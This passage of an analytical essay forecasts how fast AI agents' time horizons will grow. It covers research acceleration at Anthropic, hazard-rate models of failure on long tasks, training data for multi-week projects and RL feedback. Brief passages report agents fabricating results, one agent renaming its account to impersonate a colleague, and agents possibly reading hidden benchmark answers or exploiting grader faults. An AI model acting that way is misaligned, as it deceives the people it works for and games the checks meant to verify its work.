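This would explain much of the pattern in the public models. Zvi concedes that those models alone could support a one-time jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the newer internal models rule this out. Rodriguez also reports another reply, from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who said that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted and that the test scores were only the part left unredacted. He may be right, but readers can't weigh the redacted evidence.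 Ord's figure is still above one, so even on his reading Anthropic was improving faster than it had during the comparison period.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Its speed-up looks smaller when METR compares its models with those of other companies, and one possible explanation is that Anthropic had been behind. A company can improve quickly by copying what its rivals already know until it reaches their level, but this does not advance the frontier. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic's models were less tuned to the benchmarks than competing models, in which case the comparison understates their progress. Rodriguez writes that the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check METR's result, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by it.

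Tadepalli does dispute the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computation for their experiments. He uses a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 · C^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computation available for research. If both double, progress doubles, and by the exponents, 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to 44%. Tadepalli also gets a share below half, and says the result does not depend on this particular equation.

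One could still credit AI with the extra research compute, because AI gave Anthropic the reason to buy it. Whether the gain can continue depends on where the compute came from. If Anthropic moved it from other uses, research compute will reach the same limit as RL, because its share of total compute can't keep growing. If Anthropic's total budget grew, the gain can continue for as long as the budget keeps growing.

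### Whether AI assistance can keep speeding up research

AI assistance is the strongest candidate to succeed the RL boom, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. By Greenblatt's equation, a twelvefold increase in labour with compute fixed would make progress about 3.9 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. The staff probably overestimated the benefit, or AI helped mostly with work that was not holding research back. METR (2026) had already warned in May, when reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, that the company's staff survey was weak evidence.

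Kwa (2026), the lead author of the original time-horizon paper, based his estimate on code output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was as useful as before, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him. In Greenblatt's equation, if compute stayed fixed, doubling researchers' effective output would make progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would take 3.5 times as much labour. Kwa's result is therefore compatible with METR's estimate and with Ord's lower one.

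Faster research differs from the RL boom, which sped up progress only while developers kept multiplying the amount of RL. An AI assistant that doubles research speed keeps helping even if it never improves, as long as the remaining problems don't get harder. They probably do get harder, so whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on whether AI assistance speeds up research more than the added difficulty slows it down.

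Suppose the next model generation takes six months to develop, and each generation makes research 30% faster. If each generation also takes 20% more work than the one before, development times shrink from 6 months to 5.5 and then to 5.1. If each takes 40% more work, development times grow from 6 months to 6.5 and then to 7, even with the same help from AI. A company's progress could therefore slow even while it truthfully reported that AI was speeding up its research every year.

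METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. METR's findings are a reason to expect fast growth on well-specified tasks to last through most of 2027. They are much weaker evidence about later years, or about work whose results are hard to check.

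## Testing whether long tasks need more than a chain of short ones

An agent that can do a day's work often can't do two days' work, even though that might seem to require only doing a day's work twice. One reason is that every step carries some risk of a fatal error, so a longer task has more chances to go wrong. If this is the only reason, time horizons will keep doubling as long as developers keep halving the error rate. But long projects may also demand skills that short tasks hardly use, in which case growth could slow once tasks are long enough for the missing skills to matter.

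### A constant risk of failure

The simplest model of why success falls with task length comes from Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, an essay of May 2025. It rests on the hazard rate, which is the chance of a fatal error in the next minute of a task, given none so far. (The minutes are human working time, as they are for the time horizon.) Ord supposed that this rate stays the same from the start of a task to its end. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon, T50, as its half-life:

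success at length t = 2^(−t/T50)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Setting the success rate to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of T50 · log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The hazard rate is ln 2 divided by T50, so halving it doubles the horizon at every success rate.

The formula does not support the argument, sometimes made, that horizons must level off because errors compound. Going from an eight-hour horizon to a working month requires a 21-fold cut in the error rate, the same cut that going from 23 minutes to eight hours required. Growth slows only if each further halving of the error rate takes developers longer than the last.

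Claude Opus 4.5's results are hard to reconcile with a constant hazard rate. Its 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 289 minutes, so a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported. A constant hazard rate also seems to underestimate success on long tasks. At four times the 50% horizon, about 19 hours, it predicts a success rate of 6%, while a logistic curve through the two published horizons gives 31%.

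Results from one agent aren't conclusive. METR's confidence interval for that 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty, and at the low end a constant hazard rate would predict an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 27. METR also read both horizons off a fitted logistic curve, so the comparison is partly between that curve and the exponential one that a constant hazard rate implies. But other agents deviate in the same direction. The average slope of the fitted curves, reported in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), implies an 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard rate implies a third.

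### Why success falls more slowly than the model predicts

Hamilton (2026) went back to METR's task results and fitted a curve that lets the hazard rate change, called a Weibull curve:

success at length t = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

This is Ord's model when k is 1, but when k is lower, the hazard rate falls over the course of a task. Hamilton found k below 1 for every agent, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people who attempted the same tasks. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), mainly because all the agents deviated from his model in the same direction.

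The new Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's logistic one, and each fits better for seven models. They diverge on long tasks, where there is the least data. If both curves pass through the two published horizons of Opus 4.5, they give similar success rates at 19 hours, 26% for the Weibull and 31% for the logistic. At 77 hours, nearly two working weeks, they give 7% and 17%. Ord's original formula gives a success rate of practically zero at that length, so a forecaster who uses it for tasks far beyond the 50% horizon will be much too pessimistic.

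It is less clear why k is below 1. Agents may become less likely to fail as they work, perhaps because the riskiest steps, such as understanding the instructions and getting the program running, come early. But uneven difficulty can produce the same pattern, as Ord pointed out in 2025. Hamilton's analysis can't separate the two explanations, because it compares success on short and long tasks and doesn't follow agents through their work.

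Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on every task, with a half-life of 16 hours on the easy half of the tasks and one hour on the hard half. Over the whole collection, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, whereas a single constant rate with the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 58 minutes. The agent completes 30% of twelve-hour tasks, nearly all of them easy ones. Its hazard rate stays constant within each task, but appears to fall over the whole collection because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, which leaves mostly easy ones.

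Among tasks of similar length, GPT-5 mostly either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every attempt, which suggests that differences in difficulty explain at least part of the pattern. If accidental slips were the main cause of failure, most of those tasks would have had mixed results.

The human curve is just as ambiguous. People succeeded on about 50% of tasks of an hour and a half and over 20% of tasks of twelve hours. A constant hazard rate would predict only 0.4% at twelve hours (Ord's essay says 6.25%, but that doesn't match his own formula). People may have beaten the prediction because they are better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes. Another possible reason is that the data pool people of different ability, and the stronger ones would supply most of the successes on long tasks.

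Hamilton found no link between a model's size and its k. Larger models had lower hazard rates throughout, which lengthens all their horizons, but their hazard did not fall any faster with task length. He warns against reading much into this because the data on weaker models are thin. The estimates are also noisy. Opus 4.5's two published horizons imply a k of about 0.48, unusually close to the human value, but the fit to its task results gave a k similar to those of other agents. Ord was puzzled by this and suspected that there was too little data.

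### Skills that only long projects test

Running a long project takes skills that a half-hour bug fix barely requires. The person running it has to choose subgoals that nobody has listed, keep the parts consistent as they change, notice when the whole approach is wrong, and undo their own mistakes after other work has come to depend on them.

Steve Newman, a software engineer, makes the case from experience in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. In 2005 he and two friends spent four months building the first version of what became Google Docs, about one person-year of work. They could keep the whole system in their heads and dealt with problems as they came up. His next company, Scalyr, took about 100 person-years to build a system for searching the records of large web applications. It ran on thousands of servers, so engineers could not keep up by repairing faults one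 by one. They had to look over a month of faults and find one change that would remove a whole category. When the largest customer left, the company spent months choosing a new direction and then years rebuilding the product around it. Newman doubts that his 2005 self could have done any of this.

He also explains why dividing such a project into tasks loses something. Whoever finishes a subtask understands the problem slightly better, and twenty small insights from different parts of the project may together justify changing the plan. If each subtask goes to a fresh agent that forgets everything afterwards, nobody can combine those insights.

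The essay is weaker support for a slowdown after day-long tasks than it first appears. Newman contrasts a project of one person-year with one of a hundred, and he describes the one-year project as a series of fairly small problems. If he is right, the new skills may not matter until well after agents can do tasks that take a person a working month. He also doesn't forecast a slowdown. He was answering people who expect growth to speed up because they think an agent that can plan a month of work can plan any amount. His own dates assume that time horizons keep doubling every seven months, so that about 16 doublings take agents from two-hour tasks to 100-person-year projects around 2035. A reader with experience of language-model research replied that projects in that field usually last three or four months and are unusually easy to automate.

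*Seeing things through in the age of AI*, a personal essay, complains that AI speeds up the start of shorter projects more than the end. A first draft or a mock-up takes one prompt instead of a week, but polishing a paper that would have taken a month still takes two weeks. The remaining work is covering every use case, fixing bugs and settling matters of taste. This is one person's impression of working with AI, and it doesn't measure what an agent can finish alone. But it suggests that the last part of a project may be a different kind of work from the first, not just more of it.

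If project-level skills do improve more slowly, how would that look on a chart of horizons? Suppose ordinary slips end an agent's run once per 10 hours of human work on average, and project-level mistakes, such as pursuing the wrong approach, once per 100 hours. Developers halve the rate of slips every four months and the rate of project-level mistakes every twelve. Adding the two hazard rates gives the following:

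| Month | 50% horizon | Doubling time over the past year | Share of failures from project-level mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 hours | | 9% |
| 12 | 40 hours | 4.5 months | 29% |
| 24 | 171 hours | 5.7 months | 62% |
| 36 | 480 hours | 8.0 months | 86% |

The rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. Growth slows gradually, mostly after the horizon has passed a working week. The mistakes that later determine how fast the horizon grows cause only one failure in eleven at the start, so a steady trend up to day-long tasks is poor evidence that these mistakes won't slow growth later. The mix of failures changes earlier and more clearly than the doubling time does.

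### Experiments on how long runs fail

Each error could also make later errors more likely, which would make a long task harder than a chain of independent steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that required no planning. They gave a model a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. When they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

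Accuracy on each turn also declined. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model's history contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so the length of the record did not explain their decline. Models trained with RL to reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

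Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are from 2025, so the numbers are out of date. The experiment is still useful because it showed that a change in training could remove a flaw that might have looked like a permanent limit on long work. It can't show whether agents choose good plans, since the researchers supplied the plan.

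Real agent tasks do involve planning. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON to find where agents break down as tasks get longer. They used more than 700 tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. They lengthened some by inserting steps that the agent could not skip, and others by joining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

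In all four fields, success dropped sharply beyond a certain number of subtasks. The drop came after very few subtasks for web agents, and later for agents working on databases and operating systems. A language model sorted the failures into seven types, and on 40 runs it agreed closely with a human expert (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers conclude that planning errors and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, and that larger models alone are unlikely to fix them.

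That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Memory limits, forgotten instructions and false assumptions together made up 27.5% of the failures, so memory problems were common but not the majority. The main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, so it can't show how much a better model would help. The tasks are also long only in the number of actions. One example, finding and buying headphones for under $200, takes eight actions, which a person would finish in minutes.

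If long tasks need more than a chain of short ones, agents should succeed at a combined task less often than the product of their success rates on its parts would predict. A sharp drop in success isn't enough to show this, because compounding alone can cause one. An agent that succeeds at 60% of single subtasks would complete only 36% of pairs and 13% of groups of four if its success rates simply multiplied.

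*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., November 2026) traced individual errors through 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the larger of its two collections of runs, the error that led to failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of these errors, and invented facts or results for 26%. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. When agents did respond to trouble, they usually changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief.

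The study opens with an example from another collection. An agent had to ask a colleague where some code was. It changed the name of the account it was using to that colleague's name, asked someone else the question, and then waited 81 turns for a reply. Each mistake was easy to correct, but the agent never stopped to check for mistakes.

Early errors fit a falling hazard rate better than a constant one. If the rate were constant and agents completed a task half the time, the median first fatal error in failed runs would come 42% of the way through. For that median to be 18%, the task would have to be so hard that agents completed it only about one time in forty. This comparison is rough because the steps of a run aren't equally difficult.

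None of the responses in these runs fully removed the main error, but the researchers looked only at failures, so these findings can't be used to estimate how often agents recover. A run in which an agent caught and repaired its mistake would probably have succeeded and been excluded. There are signs of recovery even in the failed runs. In 11 of them, the main error came later than the one human reviewers had marked as decisive, usually because the agents had already repaired the marked one. The runs were also short, typically between 9 and 33 steps, and a language model annotated them, but no human checked its labels.

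### Better steps, checking and splitting

Small improvements in accuracy can have large effects on length. Sinha and colleagues express this for an agent that gets each step right with probability p and can't correct mistakes. The number of steps it can complete at success rate s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a chain of about 69 steps without an error. At 99.5% accuracy the chain can be about 139 steps long, and at 99.9% about 693. Scores on a test of single steps would therefore barely rise while the length of manageable tasks grew tenfold, so flattening scores on short tests are weak evidence of a slowdown. This doesn't show that the improvement is easy to get, because going from 99% to 99.9% means removing nine errors out of ten.

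Removing errors after they happen works just as well. If a checker finds and repairs 90% of fatal errors, the hazard rate falls tenfold and the horizon grows tenfold, which is 3.3 doublings. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 74% of their failed runs. They did not rerun the agents with such a reviewer, so the figure suggests where checking might help but is not a measured gain. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

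A bolder reply is that agents could avoid long chains altogether. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that once agents can reliably handle tasks of some length, a coordinating agent could split any well-specified project into tasks of that length. The time horizon for such projects would then rise sharply.

Splitting a long task into pieces doesn't by itself make an agent more likely to finish it. If an agent has a 50% chance on each of five eight-hour pieces, it has a 3% chance of completing all five. Splitting helps when each piece can be checked and retried. With a perfect checker and up to three independent attempts per piece, the chance of completing all five rises to 51%. But attempts often aren't independent. If a third of such pieces are beyond the agent however often it tries, as a third of mid-length tasks were for GPT-5, its chance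 of completing all five is only 13% even with unlimited attempts.

The pieces also have to fit together, and someone has to know in advance what they are. This is easiest for work such as translating a large program into another programming language, where the old program determines what every part must do. It is hardest for the projects Newman has in mind, where work on one part shows that the plan for the others was wrong. Splitting a project into pieces should therefore lengthen horizons much faster when the project is well specified, and a benchmark made up of such projects would overstate progress on the rest.

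### Data that would separate the two explanations

The most direct test is to give the same agents whole projects and, separately, the pieces of those projects, with each piece starting from correct earlier work. An agent that completes 90% of the pieces should complete about 59% of five-piece projects if they are simple chains. A result near 59% would mean that long projects need nothing beyond the pieces. A result of 20% would mean that agents fail at something the pieces don't test, such as keeping the parts consistent or recovering from an earlier mistake.

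The same experiment can show whether hazard rates fall during a run. With k at 0.6 and an eight-hour horizon, an agent would complete 16% of 40-hour projects in a single run. If the risk falls as the agent works, handing the project to five fresh agents in turn would repeat the risky early phase and cut success to 3%. If k is low only because some projects are easier than others, dividing a project would not change the success rate. Repeated attempts at the same project would also help, because the results would be consistent if failures come from uneven difficulty and mixed if they come from accidental slips.

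Researchers need longer tasks more than better statistics to choose between the Weibull and logistic curves. Based on the figures for Opus 4.5, they would need roughly 80 separate tasks of nearly two working weeks each to distinguish a 7% success rate from a 17% one. TH1.1 contains far fewer long tasks than that.

Developers could also have a person spend a little time, say ten minutes a day, correcting only the direction of an agent's work, and measure how much further the agent gets. If this extends a two-day horizon to two weeks, the agent is limited by its judgment about the project. If it barely helps, ordinary errors are still the main problem, and reducing them further should keep lengthening the horizon. The published experiments on failure used tasks far too short to answer this. Until someone runs such a test, modeling a long task as a chain of steps with uneven difficulty is the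 better default for projections up to a working month, with some probability set aside for a gradual slowdown like the one in the table.

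## Judging whether records of multi-week work are too scarce to train on

If long projects demand skills of their own, the internet may not contain the right material for models to learn them. Public text mostly consists of finished products, such as programs and research papers. People mostly never wrote down the weeks of decisions, dead ends and revisions behind them. If models must learn to run a month-long project from examples, growth in time horizons should slow as tasks become longer than the records developers can find or make. It should slow first in fields that keep few records of how the work was done.

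Kim (2026) makes this argument about software engineering in *The Conversations Beneath the Code*. In one example, an engineer asks an agent to set up a scheduling program on a new group of machines. The documentation is out of date, and only the people who recently resized the machines know the current configuration. If the engineer has just come from a meeting about the change, they mention it in the request and the agent succeeds. Otherwise, the agent relies on the documentation and fails, perhaps without anyone noticing. A log of the request and the resulting code would contain no record of the meeting.

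Kim's paper reports no experiments, so it explains how missing records could limit agents but not by how much. Its claim that frontier models complete under 10% of tasks longer than four hours was already out of date, since METR had estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours.

### What existing records show

| Record | Shows | Omits | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version-control history | Every saved change to the code, in order | Ideas dropped before anyone saved them, and most reasons | Anyone can read public ones, though people dispute how their licences apply to training; companies control private ones |
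| Issue tracker | Bug reports, requests and some of the debate | Decisions made in meetings | As for code |
| Mailing list | Long arguments about design, mainly in open-source projects | The work done between messages | Anyone can read public archives, but the writers usually keep their copyright |
| Laboratory notebook | Failed experiments as well as successful ones | Conversations and routine steps | Usually the university or employer, which rarely publishes it |
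| Company messages | Disagreements, hand-overs and changes of plan | Spoken conversations and private reasoning | The employer, within privacy law and its contracts |
| Screen recording | Each action, including mistakes | Reasons, unless the person explains them | Whoever has consent from the person and from the owner of the material on screen |

Version-control histories are useful for training despite their gaps. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, data vendors spend heavily on companies' code repositories, which contain both bugs and the engineers' fixes. A developer can give a model the code from before a fix and use the history to check whether the model's repair works. The model can practise the task this way even without a record of the engineers' reasoning to imitate.

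Company messages contain more of the reasoning but raise harder legal questions. Clubic's *Des startups en faillite vendent leurs emails et messages Slack* explains that Slack's terms give the employer ownership of everything in its workspace. That doesn't settle the privacy rights of the people who wrote the messages. Arab48's *بعد إغلاقها* (2026) reports that SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down and sell their data, requires sellers to declare that they have obtained any consents the law demands, though a declaration doesn't prove that they have. In the European Union, a company that relies on its "legitimate interest" in using personal data must also show that it needs the data and weigh that need against people's rights.

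The sale of Spirit Airlines' internal records is a large-scale example of this. Google won them at auction for $10 million in August 2026, after the airline had shut down. The flight attendants' union and 121 members of the US Congress objected. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google agreed to exclude health, drug-testing and disciplinary records and to let an independent assessor review the anonymised data. A judge approved the sale in November, so the law delayed and narrowed it but did not prevent it. HotHardware's *Google Scavenges The Corpse Of Spirit Airlines To Train AI* adds that the anonymisation must preserve the links between emails, IT tickets and code revisions. Without those links, nobody could reconstruct a project that ran for weeks across several systems.

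### What recorded projects would cost

Developers could instead pay people to record their work as they do it. At an illustrative $100 an hour, a 167-hour working month would cost $16,700. Kim expects to pay about $250 an hour, or $1,000 for a four-hour session in which a senior engineer works and then explains the reasoning while watching the recording.

| Recorded one-month projects | Human work | Cost at $100 an hour | Cost at $250 an hour |
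|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 hours | $16,700 | $41,750 |
| 1,000 | 167,000 hours | $16.7 million | $42 million |
| 100,000 | 16.7 million hours | $1.67 billion | $4.2 billion |

Nobody has published a figure for how many recordings training would need. A thousand might be enough if models already have most of the skills and only need examples of how to combine them. Kim points to an earlier result in which a small, carefully chosen set of examples taught a model to follow instructions. If models had to see many projects in every profession, 100,000 would be more realistic. A leading developer could easily afford a thousand recordings. A set of 100,000 would be expensive but still affordable, since Anthropic discussed spending up to $1 billion on simulated workplaces in 2025, according to Clubic.

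Many people can record projects at the same time. About 8,300 people could record 100,000 one-month projects in a year, and 100,000 people could do it in a month. But recording a project takes as long as the project itself. If a year-long project starts today, its record will be complete in a year, and a time horizon that doubles every four months will have doubled three times by then.

Longer recordings also cost more. If training needed the same number of recordings at every new length, each doubling of the horizon would double the cost, and a four-month doubling time would require eight times as much money every year. Inc. Russia reports that the research firm Gartner expects spending on data for AI to grow from under $1 billion in 2025 to almost $6.5 billion in 2027, or about 2.5-fold a year. If horizons could grow only as fast as this spending allowed, they would double roughly every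 nine months. The shortage would then slow their growth markedly but not stop it. This calculation assumes that learning from shorter projects doesn't reduce the number of longer ones a model needs.

### What developers buy and build

Buying archives avoids the wait and most of the cost, because the work is already done and someone else paid for it. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) reports that one founder received about $25,000 for the code of his failed crypto startup and expected about $15,000 more for its documents and messages. He described the records as two and a half years of work, so even if one person did all of it, the buyers would pay only about $8 per hour.

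Trade in such records grew quickly in 2026. Jacobs reports in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* that by April, SimpleClosure had arranged nearly 100 sales in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each. By October, its sales platform had handled more than 150 deals. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reports in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) that Protege, another data company, handled at least $100 million of deals in 2026 up to August, compared with about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Inc. Russia writes that the startup Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion within a year on company data for resale to AI developers. Micro1 pays between $100,000 and $2 million for the records of a mid-sized company.

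Developers are spending this money based on what they expect from the records rather than a measured benefit. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) notes that no company has published a test comparing real records with the alternatives. VirasoroVirtual's *Las startups que cierran venden sus datos a laboratorios de IA* (2026) reports that buyers quote widely different prices because they are guessing how many useful tasks they can extract from, for example, 100,000 lines of code.

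Many of the archives end up in RL environments, simulated workplaces in which agents practise. Surge AI, a data company, uses them to build exercises such as debugging a complex computer system or drafting a legal appeal. Vendors also build environments from scratch. ChinaTalk gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint in which a model makes slides, with criteria written by hired consultants and designers for scoring them. (Whether such criteria work for long projects is the subject of the next section.)

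Kim proposes commissioning fictional companies. Four to six professionals would spend one to three weeks on a product for invented customers, while software captured their messages, documents and code. At $100 an hour, one project would cost between $16,000 and $72,000. The records would include the arguments between engineers, designers and managers that public code lacks, and would raise far fewer confidentiality problems than a real company's archive. But people may behave somewhat differently than they do at work, because no real customer would depend on the result.

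### Generating long tasks automatically

Developers can also use software to turn existing programs into tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made 30 of the 77 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* this way. They started with a working scientific or engineering program, such as one that simulates the acoustics of a room, and varied its settings to produce several scenarios. The agent sees the inputs and outputs of six scenarios and has to write a program that behaves the same way. Three hidden scenarios then test whether its program works on new cases. The original program supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to write them.

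Each task in the benchmark had to pass three checks. The reference solution had to reproducibly earn full marks on every hidden case. The starting files had to leave substantial work for the agent. A language model also compared the instructions with the grader to check that the instructions gave enough information without revealing the answers.

The researchers still found faults in the tasks and the scoring software when they repeatedly ran agents on the benchmark's first version, whose 46 tasks were designed individually. Three of the faults had prevented some tasks from producing any score. The researchers also had to separate the grader from the agent, clear files left over from earlier scoring and check whether agents had accessed hidden answers in successful runs. A fault that agents can exploit could do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because RL would reward the model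 for using it.

The generated tasks were also much easier for the best model, GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 0.93 out of 1 on those 30 tasks and 0.54 on the other 47. When it solved a generated task, it typically needed 26 minutes and 37 steps. Those minutes measure the agent's time rather than a person's, and all runs were limited to three hours, so the result can't show that the same method produces tasks that would take a person weeks.

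It might do so with larger originals. Reproducing an entire database system from its behaviour could take a team months, and the working system would still supply the correct answers. But the method always gives the agent an exact target, so it can produce long, well-specified projects at low cost but not projects in which the main difficulty is deciding what to build. Human records of those projects would remain scarce.

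### Whether skills carry over from shorter tasks

Human records would matter much less if agents could learn from their own attempts and apply what they learned on short tasks to longer ones. An agent can improve at month-long tasks through RL only if some of its attempts succeed or earn partial credit. With a constant hazard rate, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete a 167-hour task about once in 1,400 attempts, too rarely for efficient training. On the Weibull curve with k at 0.6, it would succeed about once in 17 attempts, which would give RL successes to reward. But if k is low only because tasks differ in difficulty, the successes would come mostly from easy tasks, and the agent would get little practice at the skills it lacks.

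Some experiments suggest that developers can do without human records. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes software that generates long agent runs in which exploring, changing strategy and checking all serve one goal. Training on these runs improved performance on all 12 benchmarks tested. Sinha and colleagues found that RL training in reasoning stopped models' errors from causing more errors. The models had presumably not practised that particular test, so this result also suggests that training can transfer to new tasks. Neither result shows that the gains extend to projects lasting weeks.

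It is also easy to collect many records of agents' own runs. *IdeaTrail* (2026) contains 1,170 records of agents developing research ideas, averaging about 79,000 tokens (short fragments of text) each. But a long record may not represent much human work, and a model can learn from it only what the agent managed to do.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open-source models, describes an attempt to get past this limit. A "teacher" model that produces training examples can take in only so much text, may stop too early and fails the hardest tasks. The developers therefore had an agent make successive changes to a repository, each in a fresh session, and joined the sessions into one long training example. When the agent was about to submit a flawed solution, a second model with access to the reference solution and hidden tests inserted a hint that did not reveal the answer.

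The method still depends on human work, because the repository supplies the changes to make, their order, and the reference solutions. Since each change starts in a fresh session, the joined example may include few cases where an agent discovers a week later that an early decision was wrong. Training on it probably teaches an agent more about handling a long history than about planning a long project.

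Kim cites Yue and colleagues (2025), who argue that RL on checkable tasks mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. If that is right, practice won't teach a model a project-level skill it lacks altogether. Li and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt that skill at the generated tasks transfers to larger projects. GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 0.93 to 0.84 on the generated tasks, which involve reproducing programs. But it scored slightly lower than Sol, 0.54 to 0.57, on the other tasks, which involve repairing and auditing larger projects within three hours. This compares only two models, whose training may have differed in many ways, so it doesn't measure how well skills transfer.

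Developers could test this directly by training one copy of a model on real records of multi-week projects and another on an equally expensive set of generated tasks, then giving both new projects longer than any of the generated tasks. If the two did equally well, the shortage of human records would hardly matter. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a forecaster has little reason to expect the shortage to slow growth on well-specified software projects of up to a month, because developers can generate tasks of that kind or extract them from existing code. A slowdown is more plausible for year-long projects and for work that produces nothing a program can run or test.

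## Judging whether long outputs can be checked well enough to train on

Having month-long tasks helps only if developers can score agents' work on them. On longer tasks, each attempt takes more computation but may still return only one score, so the model gets less feedback from the same amount of computation. The score is also less reliable, because a large program or a research plan is harder to judge than a bug fix. If weak feedback is the main limit on agents, growth should slow first on projects whose results take months to confirm, and last on those that software can test at every stage.

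### One score for thousands of actions

In a simple form of RL, the model makes a batch of rollouts on the same task, and the grader scores each one 1 for passing or 0 for failing. Training compares each score with the batch average, then makes every action in the passing rollouts slightly more likely and every action in the failing ones slightly less likely. A passing rollout may contain a bad decision from which the agent happened to recover, and training reinforces that decision too. Over many rollouts such accidents cancel out, because bad decisions turn up more often in failures.

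How many rollouts this takes depends on how much a single action matters. If one choice raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%, the difference would be twice its standard error after about 30 rollouts with that choice and 30 without it. If the task is so long that the same choice raises success only from 50% to 55%, it would take about 800 of each. Training adjusts all the actions together, so it doesn't have to isolate each one, and a habit such as running the tests before submitting may appear many times in one rollout. But a score gives less information about each action when more actions share it.

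Information theory puts a ceiling on what a pass-or-fail score can convey. If an agent passes with probability p, one score carries at most

I = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A score carries 1 bit at 50% success, 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.08 bits at 1%. When an agent almost always fails, another failure is hardly news.

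Length also reduces the number of scores. Suppose a developer has enough hardware to run one agent for three days:

| Length of one rollout | Rollouts in three days | Success rate | Most information in three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 432 | 50% | 432 bits |
| 17 hours | 4 | 50% | 4 bits |
| 17 hours | 4 | 5% | 1.1 bits |
| 3 days | 1 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 3 days | 1 | 5% | 0.29 bits |

The 17-hour rows are for agents working at ten times human speed, which would finish a month-long task in 17 hours.

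Developers also run thousands of rollouts in parallel, so they can collect many scores in three days if they pay for the hardware. But running rollouts in parallel doesn't shorten the wait between training rounds. A hundred rounds of ten-minute rollouts take 17 hours, while a hundred rounds of 17-hour rollouts take 70 days. Developers can start new rollouts before the old ones finish, but then the model learns partly from what an outdated version of it did.

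Developers can mostly avoid the problem in the bottom row of the table by choosing tasks near the agent's current time horizon, where it succeeds about half the time, and moving to longer tasks as it improves. Each score then still carries about one bit, but each rollout costs more as the tasks get longer. If each doubling of the horizon required the same number of rollouts, each twice as expensive as before, a training budget that grew fourfold a year would allow the horizon to double every six months. Growth would slow from a four-month doubling time but would not stop. The slowdown is stronger once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute spending, which is when *METR Time Horizons*, the February forecast discussed earlier, predicted that growth would slow. More efficient training or faster agents would offset some of the extra cost.

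### Passing the tests and doing good work

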